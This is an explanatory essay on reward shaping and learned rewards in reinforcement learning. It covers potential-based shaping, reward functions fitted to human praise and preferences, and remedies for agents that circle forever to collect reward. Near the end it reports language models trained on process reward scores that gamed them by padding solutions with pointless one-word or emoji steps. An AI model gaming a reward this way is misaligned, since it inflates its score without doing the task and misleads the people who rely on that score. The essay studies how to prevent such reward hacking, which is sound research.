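It is hard to find another kind of bonus that removes the false solutions and is still safe in every environment. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) state that, in the undiscounted case, the added rewards should sum to zero around every cycle, so that the agent isn't rewarded for going in circles. If the agent can get from any state to any other, such rewards always come from a potential. To see this, fix a starting state and let Φ(s) be the total added reward along any route from there to s. Any two routes to s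 must give the same total, because following each with the same route back makes a cycle whose added rewards sum to zero. A bonus that leaves the return of every cycle unchanged must therefore come from a potential, and a potential keeps every false solution.

In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) prove that, for discounted problems, potential-based shaping is the only additive change guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies, even if the designer already knows that some transitions are impossible. They assume that wherever an action could lead to different states, the agent might have a separate action for reaching each one. A step cost is outside this class, which fits the earlier finding that it can make an agent choose a quicker but riskier route.

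### Where shaping does help

Shaping is meant to speed up learning without changing the task, not to repair the Bellman equation. It can do this at γ = 1 under weaker conditions than the 1999 theorem requires. Suppose, as Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis do, that some policy terminates and that every policy that doesn't terminate earns minus infinity from some state. With finitely many states, shaping changes the total reward over any number of steps by a bounded amount, so a policy that earned minus infinity from a state still does. The shaped problem therefore satisfies the same conditions, its Bellman equation has V* − Φ as its only solution, and the optimal policies are unchanged. This result applies to Klassen's bicycle, where every step has a reward of −1.

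A good potential can greatly reduce the learning needed in such a problem. Klassen observes that if Φ = V*, the optimal value of every shaped state is zero. In a corridor where each step costs 1, a step towards the goal then earns 0 and a step away earns −2, so one step distinguishes a good action from a bad one. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) objects that this potential requires the solution in advance. In practice, designers use an estimate. Ng, Harada and Russell used minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8 in the grid world, where a move makes about 0.8 units of progress on average.

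The same choice is useless in the two rooms. V* is 1 in both, and the table shows that a potential of 1 makes every reward zero, so leaving gives the agent no more reward than walking forever.

Even under discounting, a perfect potential doesn't guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko used Φ = V* on a grid of 25 by 25 cells with a reward only at the goal. When all Q-values started at 1 or at −1, the agent had not converged after 100,000 training steps. With a start at 1, it has to try every action before it can recognise the good ones. With a start at −1, it tends to repeat whichever action it happens to try early on, because even a poor one looks better than the untried ones. A start at zero converged quickly but took much longer to become stable, and a start very close to zero removed that problem. (The paper gives this value as 0.01, but its argument calls for a value slightly below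 zero.)

There is much less theory about when shaping speeds up learning than about when it is safe. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* cites a 2022 result by Dann and co-authors that, for agents that mostly act greedily, potential-based shaping has no direct effect on efficiency, which depends instead on how optimistic the initial values are compared with the potential.

The same 2025 paper cites a proof by Gupta and co-authors that certain forms of shaping do improve efficiency for learners that build a model of their environment.

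Shaping also works well with a step cost, which makes the solution unique, so the potential affects only how long learning takes. In the two rooms, suppose each step costs 0.01 and each sweep updates A and then B. Starting from zero, value iteration now reaches the correct solution in 101 sweeps with the misleading potentials of 5 and 3, which prevented it from getting there without the step cost. With potentials of −1 and −2, it needs one sweep.

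## What goes wrong when the reward is learned from people?

So far, we have assumed the designer knows the reward exactly. For many tasks nobody can write down the reward function, so designers fit one to people's feedback or demonstrations, and the learned reward contains errors. In the two-room example, those errors determine how many solutions the Bellman equation has.

Suppose walking should earn 0, but the fitted reward function gives each walk +0.01. A lap then returns +0.02, so by the rule for loops there is no finite solution, and the agent does best by circling forever. If the fitted function gives each walk −0.01 instead, the error acts as a penalty on each step and leaves exactly one solution. A fitted lap return of exactly zero, which would preserve the original problem's many solutions, would be a coincidence. Otherwise the problem has one solution or none, depending on the sign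 of an error that nobody chose.

More loops make the bad outcome more likely, because one positive loop is enough to cause it. If ten separate pairs of rooms like A and B each have an independent error that is equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance that all ten loops are negative is 1 in 1,024.

When people supply the reward, the errors also lean towards the positive side.

### People praise more than they punish

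Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, study agents that people train by watching them and giving reward and punishment. They first looked at data from earlier projects. In one, by Thomaz and Breazeal, 16 of 18 people gave more positive than negative feedback during the first quarter of training, when the agent usually performs worst. In two others, people taught agents to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill. Of these 46 trainers, 45 gave more reward than punishment, and one gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents couldn't clear ten lines a game, but their trainers gave more reward than punishment.

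A small experiment supports this. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, showed 14 people recordings of a robot moving a soft toy to a target. Half of the recordings were clear failures. On average, people gave 1.71 times as much positive as negative feedback. The ratio was 2.65 when the robot had a cuter face, though the difference between the faces could be due to chance (p = 0.061).

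Suppose a trainer in the two-room example gives +1 for every step towards the goal and doesn't react to steps in the wrong direction. Walking from B to A earns 1, leaving from A earns 1, and walking back to B earns 0. The trainer has rewarded the right action in each room, but a lap from B to A and back earns 1, so it is a positive circuit. An agent that maximizes total reward does best by repeatedly undoing its progress to earn the same reward again.

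The trainer might try to outweigh the circuit with a large reward G for leaving. Knox and Stone point out in their earlier conference paper, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, that no G is large enough at γ = 1. The agent always gains by delaying its exit, because leaving now earns G, leaving after one more lap earns G + 1, and never leaving earns an infinite total.

With discounting, a finite reward G for leaving is enough to match the value of circling. From A, circling forever is worth γ/(1 − γ²), which is about 1.4 at γ = 0.7, 4.7 at γ = 0.9 and 50 at γ = 0.99. A trainer whose key gives +1 per press would therefore need about 50 presses at the exit to match circling at γ = 0.99. If the reward for leaving is 1, circling is worth more whenever γ is above about 0.618.

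### The same rewards at fifteen discount factors

Knox and Stone first tested this prediction in mountain car, a standard problem in which a car must drive back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. They fitted a reward function to the recorded feedback of each of 19 people who had trained such a car. They then held each function fixed and used it to train new agents at 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. Training lasted 4,000 episodes of at most 400 steps.

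At γ = 1, the car ran out of time in every one of the last 500 episodes with all 19 reward functions, which is the worst possible performance. At γ = 0.99, the same happened with 18 of them. Yet with all 19 functions, the agent collected more predicted human reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched the agents trained on five of the functions at γ = 1, and each was circling. The agents at γ = 1 often drove well at first and then quickly got worse, as one would expect if they took time to find a circuit.

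Because the reward functions were the same at every γ, differences between trainers can't explain the decline. However, the original trainers had taught an agent that used γ = 0 and so maximized only immediate reward. They might have given different feedback if they had seen the car circling.

### Training agents live

In the next experiment, people trained agents that already used the discount factor being tested. Knox and Stone recruited participants online and asked them to teach a simulated robot frog to find water as fast as possible. The frog moved through a grid of 30 cells, and the shortest route took 19 steps. One key gave +1 and another gave −1, and participants could press a key repeatedly to give stronger feedback.

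The program fitted a reward function to the key presses and ran about 40 sweeps of value iteration per step. The frog therefore acted almost optimally for the current reward function, so poor planning was unlikely to explain a failure to reach the water. Training stopped when the frog had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps.

Knox and Stone randomly assigned ten people to each of five discount factors and excluded some for errors or too little feedback. They report group sizes and p-values and chart the success rates, but they don't give the number of successes. The counts below are the only ones that match the reported tests.

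| γ | Trainers | Agents that reached the water all five times | p-value compared with γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | |
| 0.7 | 8 | 7 | 0.4444 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 | 0.0325 |
| 0.99 | 7 | no test reported | |
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 0.0006 |

Within each group, every agent that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of reward to punishment than every agent that did. The ratio separating failure from success fell as γ rose, so trainers at higher discount factors had to punish more relative to reward to succeed. Some trainers realized this, including one at γ = 0.9 who reported that the frog hardly responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked. At γ = 0, all trainers gave more reward than punishment, while at 0.99 and 1 most gave more punishment.

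Knox and Stone then searched the fitted reward functions for positive circuits and found at least one in 35 of the 42, or 83.3%. (The paper's preview of its results gives 86.6%, which doesn't match the count.) Half of the trainers who mostly punished had created one. A trainer's feedback can be negative overall while one small loop stays positive, and at γ = 1 one such loop is enough. In this grid, even walking into a wall counts as a loop, because the frog stays where it is.

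The groups were small and the trainers chose how much to praise, so the link between praise and failure is only a correlation. But failing agents received relatively more praise, whereas we would expect them to receive more punishment if failure were shaping the feedback. The mountain car results, where the feedback was fixed, also support the positive-circuit explanation.

### Ignoring future reward

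The simplest remedy is to set γ = 0. The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted reward in its current state and never adds rewards together, so a loop's return doesn't affect its choice. In the two-room example, the agent leaves A because leaving earns praise and walking back doesn't.

Earlier researchers had discounted future human reward heavily without explaining why. Knox and Stone found that previous systems for learning from human reward mostly used discount factors between 0 and 0.9. One used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for about 13% of its value.

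A low γ also fits what people seem to mean by their feedback. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) ask in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* whether teachers expect a learner to maximise its total reward or to treat each reward as a comment on the action just taken. People trained a virtual animal in both experiments, and their feedback fitted the second model better each time. Ho, Cushman and colleagues later took the same position in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*. If praise means "that was the right action", adding it up over a lap has no clear meaning.

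People's feedback also depends on how good the learner already is. Bahrpeyma cites a 2017 finding by MacGlashan and co-authors that trainers tend to reward a learner for improving on its current performance. Such feedback is closer to an advantage than to an ordinary reward, since an advantage measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour. No action has a positive advantage relative to an optimal policy, so no loop could have a positive return if feedback were measured that way. But many actions are better than a beginner's usual behaviour, and a reward function fitted to early praise for them can still reward them after the learner has improved.

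The drawback of γ = 0 is that the trainer has to teach the right action in every state. The agent learns these actions but not the goal of the task, so if someone blocks its route, its values don't help it find another.

### Removing the end of the task

Knox and Stone's other remedy keeps γ high but sends the agent back to the start when it reaches the goal, so it keeps earning reward. In the original task, reaching the goal is in effect a penalty, because the praise then stops.

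Suppose leaving A takes the agent back to B. An agent that always leaves now earns 1 on every step, while one that circles between the rooms earns 1 on every second step. Leaving is better at any γ between 0 and 1, even without a special reward for it from the trainer. More generally, adding a constant b to every reward in an endless task raises the value of every policy by b/(1 − γ), so a uniform excess of praise doesn't change which policy is best, but an uneven excess can. If the trainer gave 1.2 for walking from A back to B, circling would earn 1.1 per step on average and would again be better.

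The remedy worked well in the grid when Knox and Stone repeated the experiment with about 20 trainers per discount factor. At γ = 0.99, 19 of 23 agents reached the water five times, compared with 14 of 20 at γ = 0.9 and 12 of 23 at γ = 1. The difference between 0.99 and 1 was marginally significant (p = 0.0574), and no other pair differed significantly. Among the groups with γ below 1, successful trainers no longer became harsher as γ increased.

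The agents trained at γ = 0.99 had also learned something about the goal. Knox and Stone placed each successful agent in ten cells off the best route, and 18 of the 19 at γ = 0.99 reached the water from all ten. When they then blocked the best route, nine of the 19 found another way, compared with one of 12 at γ = 1, one of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values. Some of this advantage may come from differences in the cells the agents visited during training.

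This remedy is for high discount factors, not undiscounted learning. At γ = 1, an endless task with positive rewards gives infinite returns to good and bad policies alike. Average reward would distinguish them, but Knox and Stone didn't test it.

Other ways to offset the praise require knowledge that the designer may not have. Knox and Stone considered making every reward negative, which would remove all positive circuits, but rejected it because the agent would then want to end the task any way it could, even by failing. Eggers and colleagues tried randomly turning some praise into punishment when a trainer often praised bad actions. The method did better than the original in a few short tests on a grid game, but it uses the task's true reward to identify bad actions, and a designer who has that reward needs the trainer less.

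### When updates favour nearby states

Full sweeps are easy with 30 cells, but most real tasks have too many states for them. Learning programs usually focus on states near the agent. Q-learning, for example, updates only the states the agent visits. Knox and Stone therefore repeated the continuing task at γ = 0.99 with a planner that updated values only along simulated 40-step paths from the frog's current position.

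Using the local planner undid much of the benefit. The frog was much less likely to reach the water ten times (p = 0.0001), and it first got there after 272 steps on average, compared with 93 with full sweeps. The local planner also made fewer updates per step, but Knox and Stone doubt that this explains the difference, because four times as many updates would have extended its exhaustive search by less than one step.

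The researchers suspect that positive reward and local updates reinforce each other. All values started at zero, and most feedback was positive, so the cells near the frog gained value while distant ones stayed at zero. The frog then preferred those nearby cells, which brought them still more updates. It also stayed away from the cells near the water, so the trainer could not praise it there.

In theory, the values would still converge to the correct ones if the agent kept updating every cell. But the reward function keeps changing, and a session of 450 steps may end long before the values of distant cells converge. Higher starting values would encourage exploration, but Knox and Stone warn that an agent exploring against its trainer's feedback would seem unable to learn and would exhaust the trainer's patience.

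With local updates, making the task continuing gave no clear overall advantage in the grid, but it may have helped agents keep what they had learned. After first completing the best route, 4 of 11 agents in the continuing task later did worse, compared with 7 of 9 in the episodic one. This difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.0923).

The results were more favourable in mountain car. With the frozen reward functions and a learner that also favoured nearby states, the continuing version did better than the episodic one at every γ from 0.3 upwards, taking 153 fewer steps per episode at γ = 0.99. But performance fell as γ rose above 0.7 and was especially poor above 0.9.

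In a final experiment, Knox and Stone added a pit closer to the start than the water. Falling in ended the episode in the episodic version and sent the frog back to the start in the continuing version. A trainer who punished every step in the episodic version would now teach the frog to jump into the pit. Full sweeps in the continuing task again worked best, but some of the differences were not significant, with only 14 to 16 trainers per group.

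But in the episodic version with the pit, the local planner did better than full sweeps (p = 0.0365 for reaching the water ten times). Knox and Stone suggest that the weaker planner was less likely to find the positive circuits. If so, better optimisation can make behaviour worse when the learned reward favours the wrong policy.

### Imitation learning has a bias in either direction

A program can also learn a reward from people's demonstrations. In adversarial imitation learning, a classifier estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert rather than the agent, and the agent earns reward for actions that look like the expert's. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows that the formula for this reward can matter more than what the classifier has learned.

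The sign of a learned reward can come from the designer's formula rather than from a human habit of praising. One common formula, −log(1 − D), is never negative, and another, log D, is never positive. Programs usually give zero reward after an episode ends, so the first formula makes agents avoid ending it and the second makes them hurry to end it.

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the problem with three states that match the two rooms and the goal. The expert walks from B to A and leaves. Suppose the agent does one extra lap first. Walking from B to A makes up half of the expert's actions and half of the agent's, so an ideal classifier gives it D = ½. Leaving makes up half of the expert's actions but only a quarter of the agent's, so it gets D = ⅔. The expert never walks back from A to B, so that action gets D = 0.

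With natural logarithms, the first formula gives rewards of 0.69 for walking to A, 1.10 for leaving and 0 for walking back. At γ = 1, copying the expert exactly earns 1.79, but the agent earns 2.48 by adding an extra lap.

The same formula helps in a simulated task where a one-legged robot has to hop without falling. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the classifier with one that always answered ½, so the agent earned the same positive reward for every step and learned nothing from the expert. It still reached about a third of the expert's score, because staying upright prolonged the episode. The formula failed completely on tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block quickly, even with 600 human demonstrations.

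A test that happens to match the bias can therefore make a poor method look good. *DERAIL* (2020) turns the three-state example into two diagnostic tasks in which the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or end the episode early. Every step earns +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so a method that always prolongs episodes, or always cuts them short, does well on one task and badly on the other.

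Kostrikov and colleagues solve this by also learning a reward for the state after the episode ends. If that reward is r per step, ending the episode is worth an additional γr/(1 − γ), so the agent can learn from the expert's behaviour whether ending is desirable. With this change, the robot arm learned its tasks. But the method depends on discounting, because at γ = 1 the additional value is infinite unless r is exactly zero, and a reward of zero is what caused the problem.

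Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, also object that a single learned value for the end of an episode may not distinguish success from failure when both are possible. They instead use the reward log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative. In their idealised analysis, an expert action earns +R and any other action earns −R, so going back and forth gains nothing. If the rewards are only R and 0, they find that looping beats finishing for γ of at least 0.618, the same threshold as for the praised agent in the two rooms.

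At γ = 1, their correction gives a lap a return of R − R = 0. Leaving then has the higher return, but the Bellman equation again has infinitely many solutions. A real classifier also won't achieve this balance exactly. Kostrikov and colleagues found that early in training the classifier easily recognises the agent's clumsy actions, so the same formula gives mostly negative rewards and the agent learns to end episodes early.

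### Recent work still has to manage endings

Newer methods still use these formulas. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) started their search for better formulas from a set that includes all three. For simulated robots, they followed the usual practice of making every episode last 1,000 steps, which prevents the agent from gaining reward by changing an episode's length. They didn't fix the length for a set of small arcade games, because doing so made performance significantly worse.

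In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) use a learned reward to improve a large robot-control model. They warn that, in tasks that end on success, positive rewards encourage the agent to "stay alive" and never finish. They therefore subtract the highest possible reward from every reward, so that none is positive. The method succeeded at least 90% of the time on five of six simulated tasks. In those tasks, only success triggers the end state, so Knox and Stone's objection to negative rewards doesn't apply. It would apply to a robot that could also end the task by dropping something.

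Ending an episode can bias an agent even when the feedback itself contributes no reward. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), a human expert stops a robot when it is about to go wrong, and the robot then refines its earlier policy. When the program treated each stop as a real ending, the robot learned to avoid interventions even though the reward for them was zero, because a stop cut off all future reward. It abandoned its earlier policy to avoid them, and its success rate collapsed. The remedy was to stop the episode but still count the estimated value of the next state, as a learner should at a time limit that isn't part of the task.

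## Do the shaping remedies still work on learned rewards?

Potential-based shaping can't remove a positive circuit from a learned reward, because at γ = 1 it leaves the total reward around every circuit unchanged. In the earlier example, where the fitted reward is +0.01 for each walk between the two rooms, potentials of 5 for A and 3 for B change the rewards to −1.99 for walking to B and 2.01 for walking back. The round trip still returns +0.02, so the agent still circles forever.

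A learned reward may already contain shaping, however, depending on what people had in mind when they gave feedback.

### Mistaking advantage for reward

A common way to learn a reward is from comparisons. A person watches two short clips of behaviour, called segments, and picks the better one. A program fits a reward function to many such choices. The usual method assumes that people compare the sums of rewards within the segments, and that if the first sum exceeds the second by x, they pick the first segment with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

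Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people often judge a segment by the quality of its decisions instead of its sum of rewards. Suppose every step gives a reward of −1, and one segment moves two steps towards the goal while the other moves two steps away. Both sums are −2, so the usual model predicts a coin flip, yet most people would prefer the first segment. Its regret, the return lost through bad decisions, is 0. The second segment's regret is 4, because the agent wastes two steps and needs two more to get back. With regret in place of the sums, the formula predicts that people choose the first segment 98% of the time.

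The regret of an action is minus its optimal advantage, A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s), where Q* is the true Q-function. The best action in a state has advantage 0 and every other action has a negative one. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, ask what happens if people choose by regret but the program assumes that they compare sums of rewards. The program then fits the advantage and treats it as a reward. In a deterministic task at γ = 1, this "reward" is

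A*(s, a) = r(s, a) + V*(next state) − V*(s),

which is the true reward shaped with the potential Φ = V*.

In the two-room example with an exit reward of +1 and a penalty of 0.5 for each walk, V* is 1 in A and 0.5 in B. The advantage is 0 for leaving, −1 for walking from A to B and 0 for walking back. A lap from A to B and back totals −1, the same as under the true reward, so an agent that maximises the sum of advantages leaves at once.

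Without fitting errors, the mistake is therefore mostly harmless. No advantage is positive, and the agent can always collect 0 by taking the best action, so every state has an optimal value of 0. Looking ahead adds nothing, so the discount factor no longer affects the choice of action. Knox and colleagues also found that Q-learning in 100 small grid worlds needed less experience with a fitted advantage as its reward than with the true reward.

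They also conclude that the optimal policies stay the same, but their proof assumes that every greedy policy for the true values is optimal. That assumption fails in the original two rooms, where shaping with V* makes every reward 0, so leaving earns no more than staying.

### Errors and the largest loop return

Suppose that each walk again has a reward of −0.5 and the fitted advantage is 0.6 too high for each walk. A lap now returns −1 + 1.2 = +0.2, so an agent that adds up the fitted values circles forever. An agent that takes the highest-rated action still leaves, because it compares 0 for leaving with −0.4 for walking.

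Knox and colleagues predicted from this reasoning when the two ways of using a fitted advantage would give different results. An agent that treats the function as a reward never finishes if the largest loop return is positive, and always finishes if it is negative. Either tendency can help or hurt, depending on whether the agent should finish.

The experiment tested the prediction in 90 grid worlds of 3 to 10 cells. The best policy ended the task in 60 of them and continued forever in the other 30. A program generated the preferences from regret, with or without random errors. There were 10, 100 or 1,000 preferences, over segments of one or two steps, which made 1,080 runs in total. The two ways of using the function performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the difference was in the predicted direction. In the other two, both agents were close to optimal.

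The calculations used γ = 0.999 to keep the values finite, so they test the undiscounted argument only approximately. At that γ, a loop that averages +0.1 per step is worth about 100, more than any prize in these grids.

Knox and colleagues could not explain what determines the largest loop return of a fitted reward function. A designer who knows the possible moves can still use Guillot and Stauffer's linear programming test to check the sign of that return before training.

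### A constant that comparisons can't reveal

More data doesn't always determine the sign of the learned rewards. Knox and colleagues showed in 2022 that comparisons between segments of equal length provide no information about a constant added to every reward. If each segment has three steps, adding c to every reward adds 3c to both sums and leaves their difference unchanged, so all the shifted reward functions fit the data equally well.

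Adding a constant to every reward changes the total reward of a loop. A four-step loop with a reward of −1 per step returns −4. Adding 1.5 to every reward turns each step into +0.5 and the loop into +2, so an agent that should have finished quickly now never finishes. The hidden constant in a learned reward acts as a per-step penalty or bonus of unknown size. It does no harm if every run has the same length, which may be one reason researchers often fix the length of their tasks.

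The same constant is missing when people choose by regret but the program is fitted as if they chose by sums of rewards, because the fit still depends only on differences between equal-length sums. A program that models regret doesn't have this problem, since shifting the reward can change which actions are optimal, and therefore the regrets and the predicted choices.

Common training tricks set a constant in the learned reward without anyone choosing it. One trick shifts the fitted rewards to average zero over the data. Suppose the data contain 99 ordinary steps worth −1 and one final step. If the final step is a success worth +50, the average is −0.49 and an ordinary step becomes −0.51. If it is a failure worth −50, the average is −1.49 and an ordinary step becomes +0.49. The agent then has a reason never to finish, only because the data contained a failure instead of a success.

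### Adding steps after the end

Knox and colleagues propose to determine the constant using segments in which the task ends early. The agent then stays in an absorbing state, which it can never leave. The program sets the reward there to 0 and fills the rest of the segment with steps in that state.

In one example, the first segment has three ordinary steps at −1 each, and the second has one such step, which ends the task, followed by two steps at 0. The sums are −3 and −1, so people should pick the second segment 88% of the time. If the fitted function adds 1.5 to each ordinary step but not to the steps after the task ends, the sums become +1.5 and +0.5 and the predicted share drops to 27%, so preference data can distinguish the two functions in this case.

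The effect was large with human data. Knox and colleagues asked people to compare segments from a delivery task with a reward of +50 for arriving, −50 for hitting a sheep and a small penalty for each move. They scored performance so that 1 is optimal and 0 matches an agent acting at random. When they left out the comparisons that involved early endings, the usual method scored −12.7 and the method based on regret scored 0.999. Both methods did well when those comparisons were included. When they split the full data into five or ten parts, every fitted reward function led to near-optimal behaviour.

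The 2023 experiments gave a similar result for fitted advantages. Adding steps after the end moved the highest fitted value in each state closer to 0, its correct value. Agents that treated these advantages as rewards then performed significantly better with every amount of data except the smallest, 300 preferences. (The caption of the relevant chart swaps the two kinds of agent, but the main text and an appendix support this reading.) The highest values still weren't exactly 0, and Knox and colleagues warn that an arbitrary bias for or against finishing often remains.

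The method also assumes that people assign zero value to the time after an episode ends. If finishing frees a robot for other useful work, people may value each later step at, say, +0.5. Fixing that value at 0 makes the learned reward for every step before the end 0.5 too low, so the robot will rush to finish.

### Subtracting the highest value in each state

Knox and colleagues also subtracted each state's highest fitted value from the values of all its actions, so that the highest value in every state became 0. No reward is then positive, so no positive circuit can remain. A potential couldn't do this, because the amount subtracted in one state isn't added back in the next. In the 90 small grid worlds, agents that added up the shifted values performed exactly like agents that took the highest-rated action.

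However, the shift can create zero-return loops. Suppose the fitted values are 0.2 for leaving, 0.3 for walking from A to B and 0.4 for walking back. A lap returns +0.7, so the Bellman equation has no finite solution. After the shift, leaving is worth −0.1 and both walks are worth 0. A lap now returns 0, and the Bellman equation has infinitely many solutions, because A and B can share any value of −0.1 or more.

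In general, a loop returns 0 after the shift exactly when each of its actions has the highest rating in its state or ties for it. An agent that always takes the highest-rated action could circle there too, so the shift adds no new ranking mistake. If leaving were rated 0.5 instead of 0.2, a lap would return −0.2 after the shift and the agent would correctly leave.

But the starting estimate matters again. After the shift, the optimal value of every state is zero, so a program that starts with estimates of zero is already correct. A program that starts at 5 may keep that value in a zero-return loop and so lead the agent into the loop from states where it would otherwise have finished.

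Knox and colleagues advise against the shift for other reasons. A designer who is confident that people choose by regret can take the highest-rated action directly, which is simpler and needs no further learning. If people really compare sums of rewards, the shift can change the best policy. For example, suppose an agent at a fork can reach the goal in one step or in ten, and every step has a reward of −1. The highest reward in each state is then −1, so the shift makes every reward 0 and the rewards no longer favor the short route. Finding the highest reward in each state is also impractical when there are many actions, as there are for a language model choosing a whole response.

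### Potentials that change during learning

A designer may also want to learn the potential. The original shaping theorem assumed a fixed potential, and *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) extended its guarantee to potentials that change over time. The added reward is γ times the next state's potential minus the current state's potential, each measured when the agent arrives in that state. At γ = 1, the terms still cancel over a run that ends at a goal with potential 0.

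If the potential changes over time, the shaping terms no longer cancel over each lap. A lap from state A back to A adds the change in A's potential during that lap, so a rising potential temporarily rewards circling. If the potential stays within fixed bounds, the total shaping over any number of laps is also bounded, and a positive circuit in the learned reward eventually outweighs it.

A potential that falls without limit doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose each lap earns +0.02 and the potential starts at 0 and falls by 0.02 per step. Each lap now loses 0.02, but the agent gets all the shaping losses back when it leaves, because the goal's potential is 0. Circling for n laps and then leaving still earns 1 + 0.02n, so one more lap before leaving always increases the total reward.

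Potential-based advice, a method by Harutyunyan and co-authors, is meant to turn any bonus into a potential. It learns state–action values with the negative of the bonus as the reward, and uses those values as the potential. Suppose the bonus is +0.1 for every walk between the rooms and γ = 0.9. If the agent keeps walking, the potential of each walk settles at −0.1/(1 − 0.9) = −1. The shaping reward is then 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1, which is the original bonus.

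*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian et al., 2020) identifies the flaw. The agent ends up maximising the true reward plus the advice, so bad advice can change its final policy. When potentials depend on actions, the agent must add each action's current potential back to its estimate before comparing actions. The original method added back only the initial potential, which was zero. Adding back the current potential restores the correct ranking but also cancels the advice. The paper's alternative lets the advice influence the choice of actions directly and then phases it out.

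At γ = 1, no fixed potential can reproduce this advice, because the potential for walking from A would have to be both 0.1 below and 0.1 above the potential for walking from B.

### Bonuses for curiosity

Rewarding an agent for exploring, for example with a bonus for unfamiliar states, is called intrinsic motivation. The bonuses change as the agent learns, and the agent may pursue them instead of its task. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), by Forbes and co-authors, presents a way to convert such bonuses so that they leave the optimal policies unchanged.

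The agent receives the bonuses as usual, and the program subtracts all of them on the last step of the episode. For this to work, a bonus must not depend on the agent's later actions (*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, 2025). In the two rooms with a bonus of 0.01 per walk, an agent that walks 100 times collects 1 in bonuses and loses it on leaving. Its total reward is still 1, the same as if it had left immediately.

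At γ = 1, the method depends on the episode ending, because an agent that never leaves keeps its bonuses. A time limit can end the episode, as long as the program subtracts the bonuses then too. One version also subtracts the average bonus from each step before the last, which removes much of the gain from circling.

A later method, generalized reward matching, can subtract bonuses earlier, though subtracting every bonus immediately would leave nothing to guide exploration. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) proves that each of the method's corrections is equivalent to some potential-based shaping. Bahrpeyma notes that the method works only on episodic tasks.

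All these conversions need a trustworthy main reward. They stop a bonus from changing the task, but they don't remove a positive circuit from a learned main reward. Treating the whole learned reward as a bonus would remove everything the agent is supposed to learn from.

### Language models that repeat themselves

A language model never returns to an earlier state while it writes, but it can repeat the same kind of step. If a learned reward scores each repetition above zero, the repetition works like a positive circuit that ends only at the length limit. The limit keeps the return finite, but the best strategy is then to keep writing until the limit is reached.

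Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, observed this in models that solve math problems. They used a process reward model, which scores each reasoning step between 0 and 1 according to whether the solution is correct so far. The total training reward was the sum of these scores plus a reward for a correct final answer.

The model learned to write many short, pointless steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. In one example, the process reward model gave five sensible steps between 0.93 and 0.98 each, and gave later steps such as "ready" and "nothing" only 0.12 and 0.13. These low scores were still positive, so the pointless steps added to the total return, which reached 146. A correct answer was worth 5, so about 42 steps at 0.12 each were worth more.

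Gao and colleagues compared several remedies on MATH, a set of competition problems. The table shows the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model when it always picks the most likely next token.

| Training reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| none (before training) | 24.90% |
| correct answer only | 30.58% |
| plus process scores, after one pass through the data | 11.16% |
| plus normalised process scores, after five passes | 12.36% |
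| plus clipped scores | 30.30% |
| plus differences of scores | 30.68% |
| plus clipping and differences | 31.44% |

Clipping subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces positive results with zero. No step then has a positive reward, so an agent can't increase its return by repeating steps. But it can still repeat a step that scores above the threshold without lowering its return, as in a zero-return loop.

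The difference method gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step. The last step gets no process reward, and the one before it keeps its full score. If the scores are p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, the process rewards from step 2 onwards add up to

(p₂ − p₃) + (p₃ − p₄) + … = p₂.

This resembles potential-based shaping, but the terms are shifted by one step. With ordinary shaping, the only potential in an action's return is that of the state before it, which the action can't affect. Here the return contains the score of the step the model has just written. The method therefore evaluates each step by its own score, as if γ were 0 for process scores, while keeping γ = 1 for the final answer. This is close to the remedy Knox and Stone used for human praise.

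Both methods prevented the collapse, but they improved little on training with the correct-answer reward alone. The best combination gained 0.86 percentage points on this model. On one of the five other models, a 7-billion-parameter version specialised in mathematics, it scored slightly lower than the correct-answer reward alone.

A fixed penalty per step worked less well. When Gao and colleagues added repeated steps to existing solutions, the results could still have a higher penalised return than the correct solution. A penalty removes a positive loop only if it exceeds the loop's average reward per step. Dividing the scores by the number of steps also failed when a solution repeated its last sentence often enough.

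### Taking the minimum instead of the sum

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) values a solution by the score of its worst step instead of the sum of its step scores. Every step up to the worst one gets the worst step's score as its return, and later steps get 0. Adding a step can never raise the minimum, so padding a solution can't increase its value.

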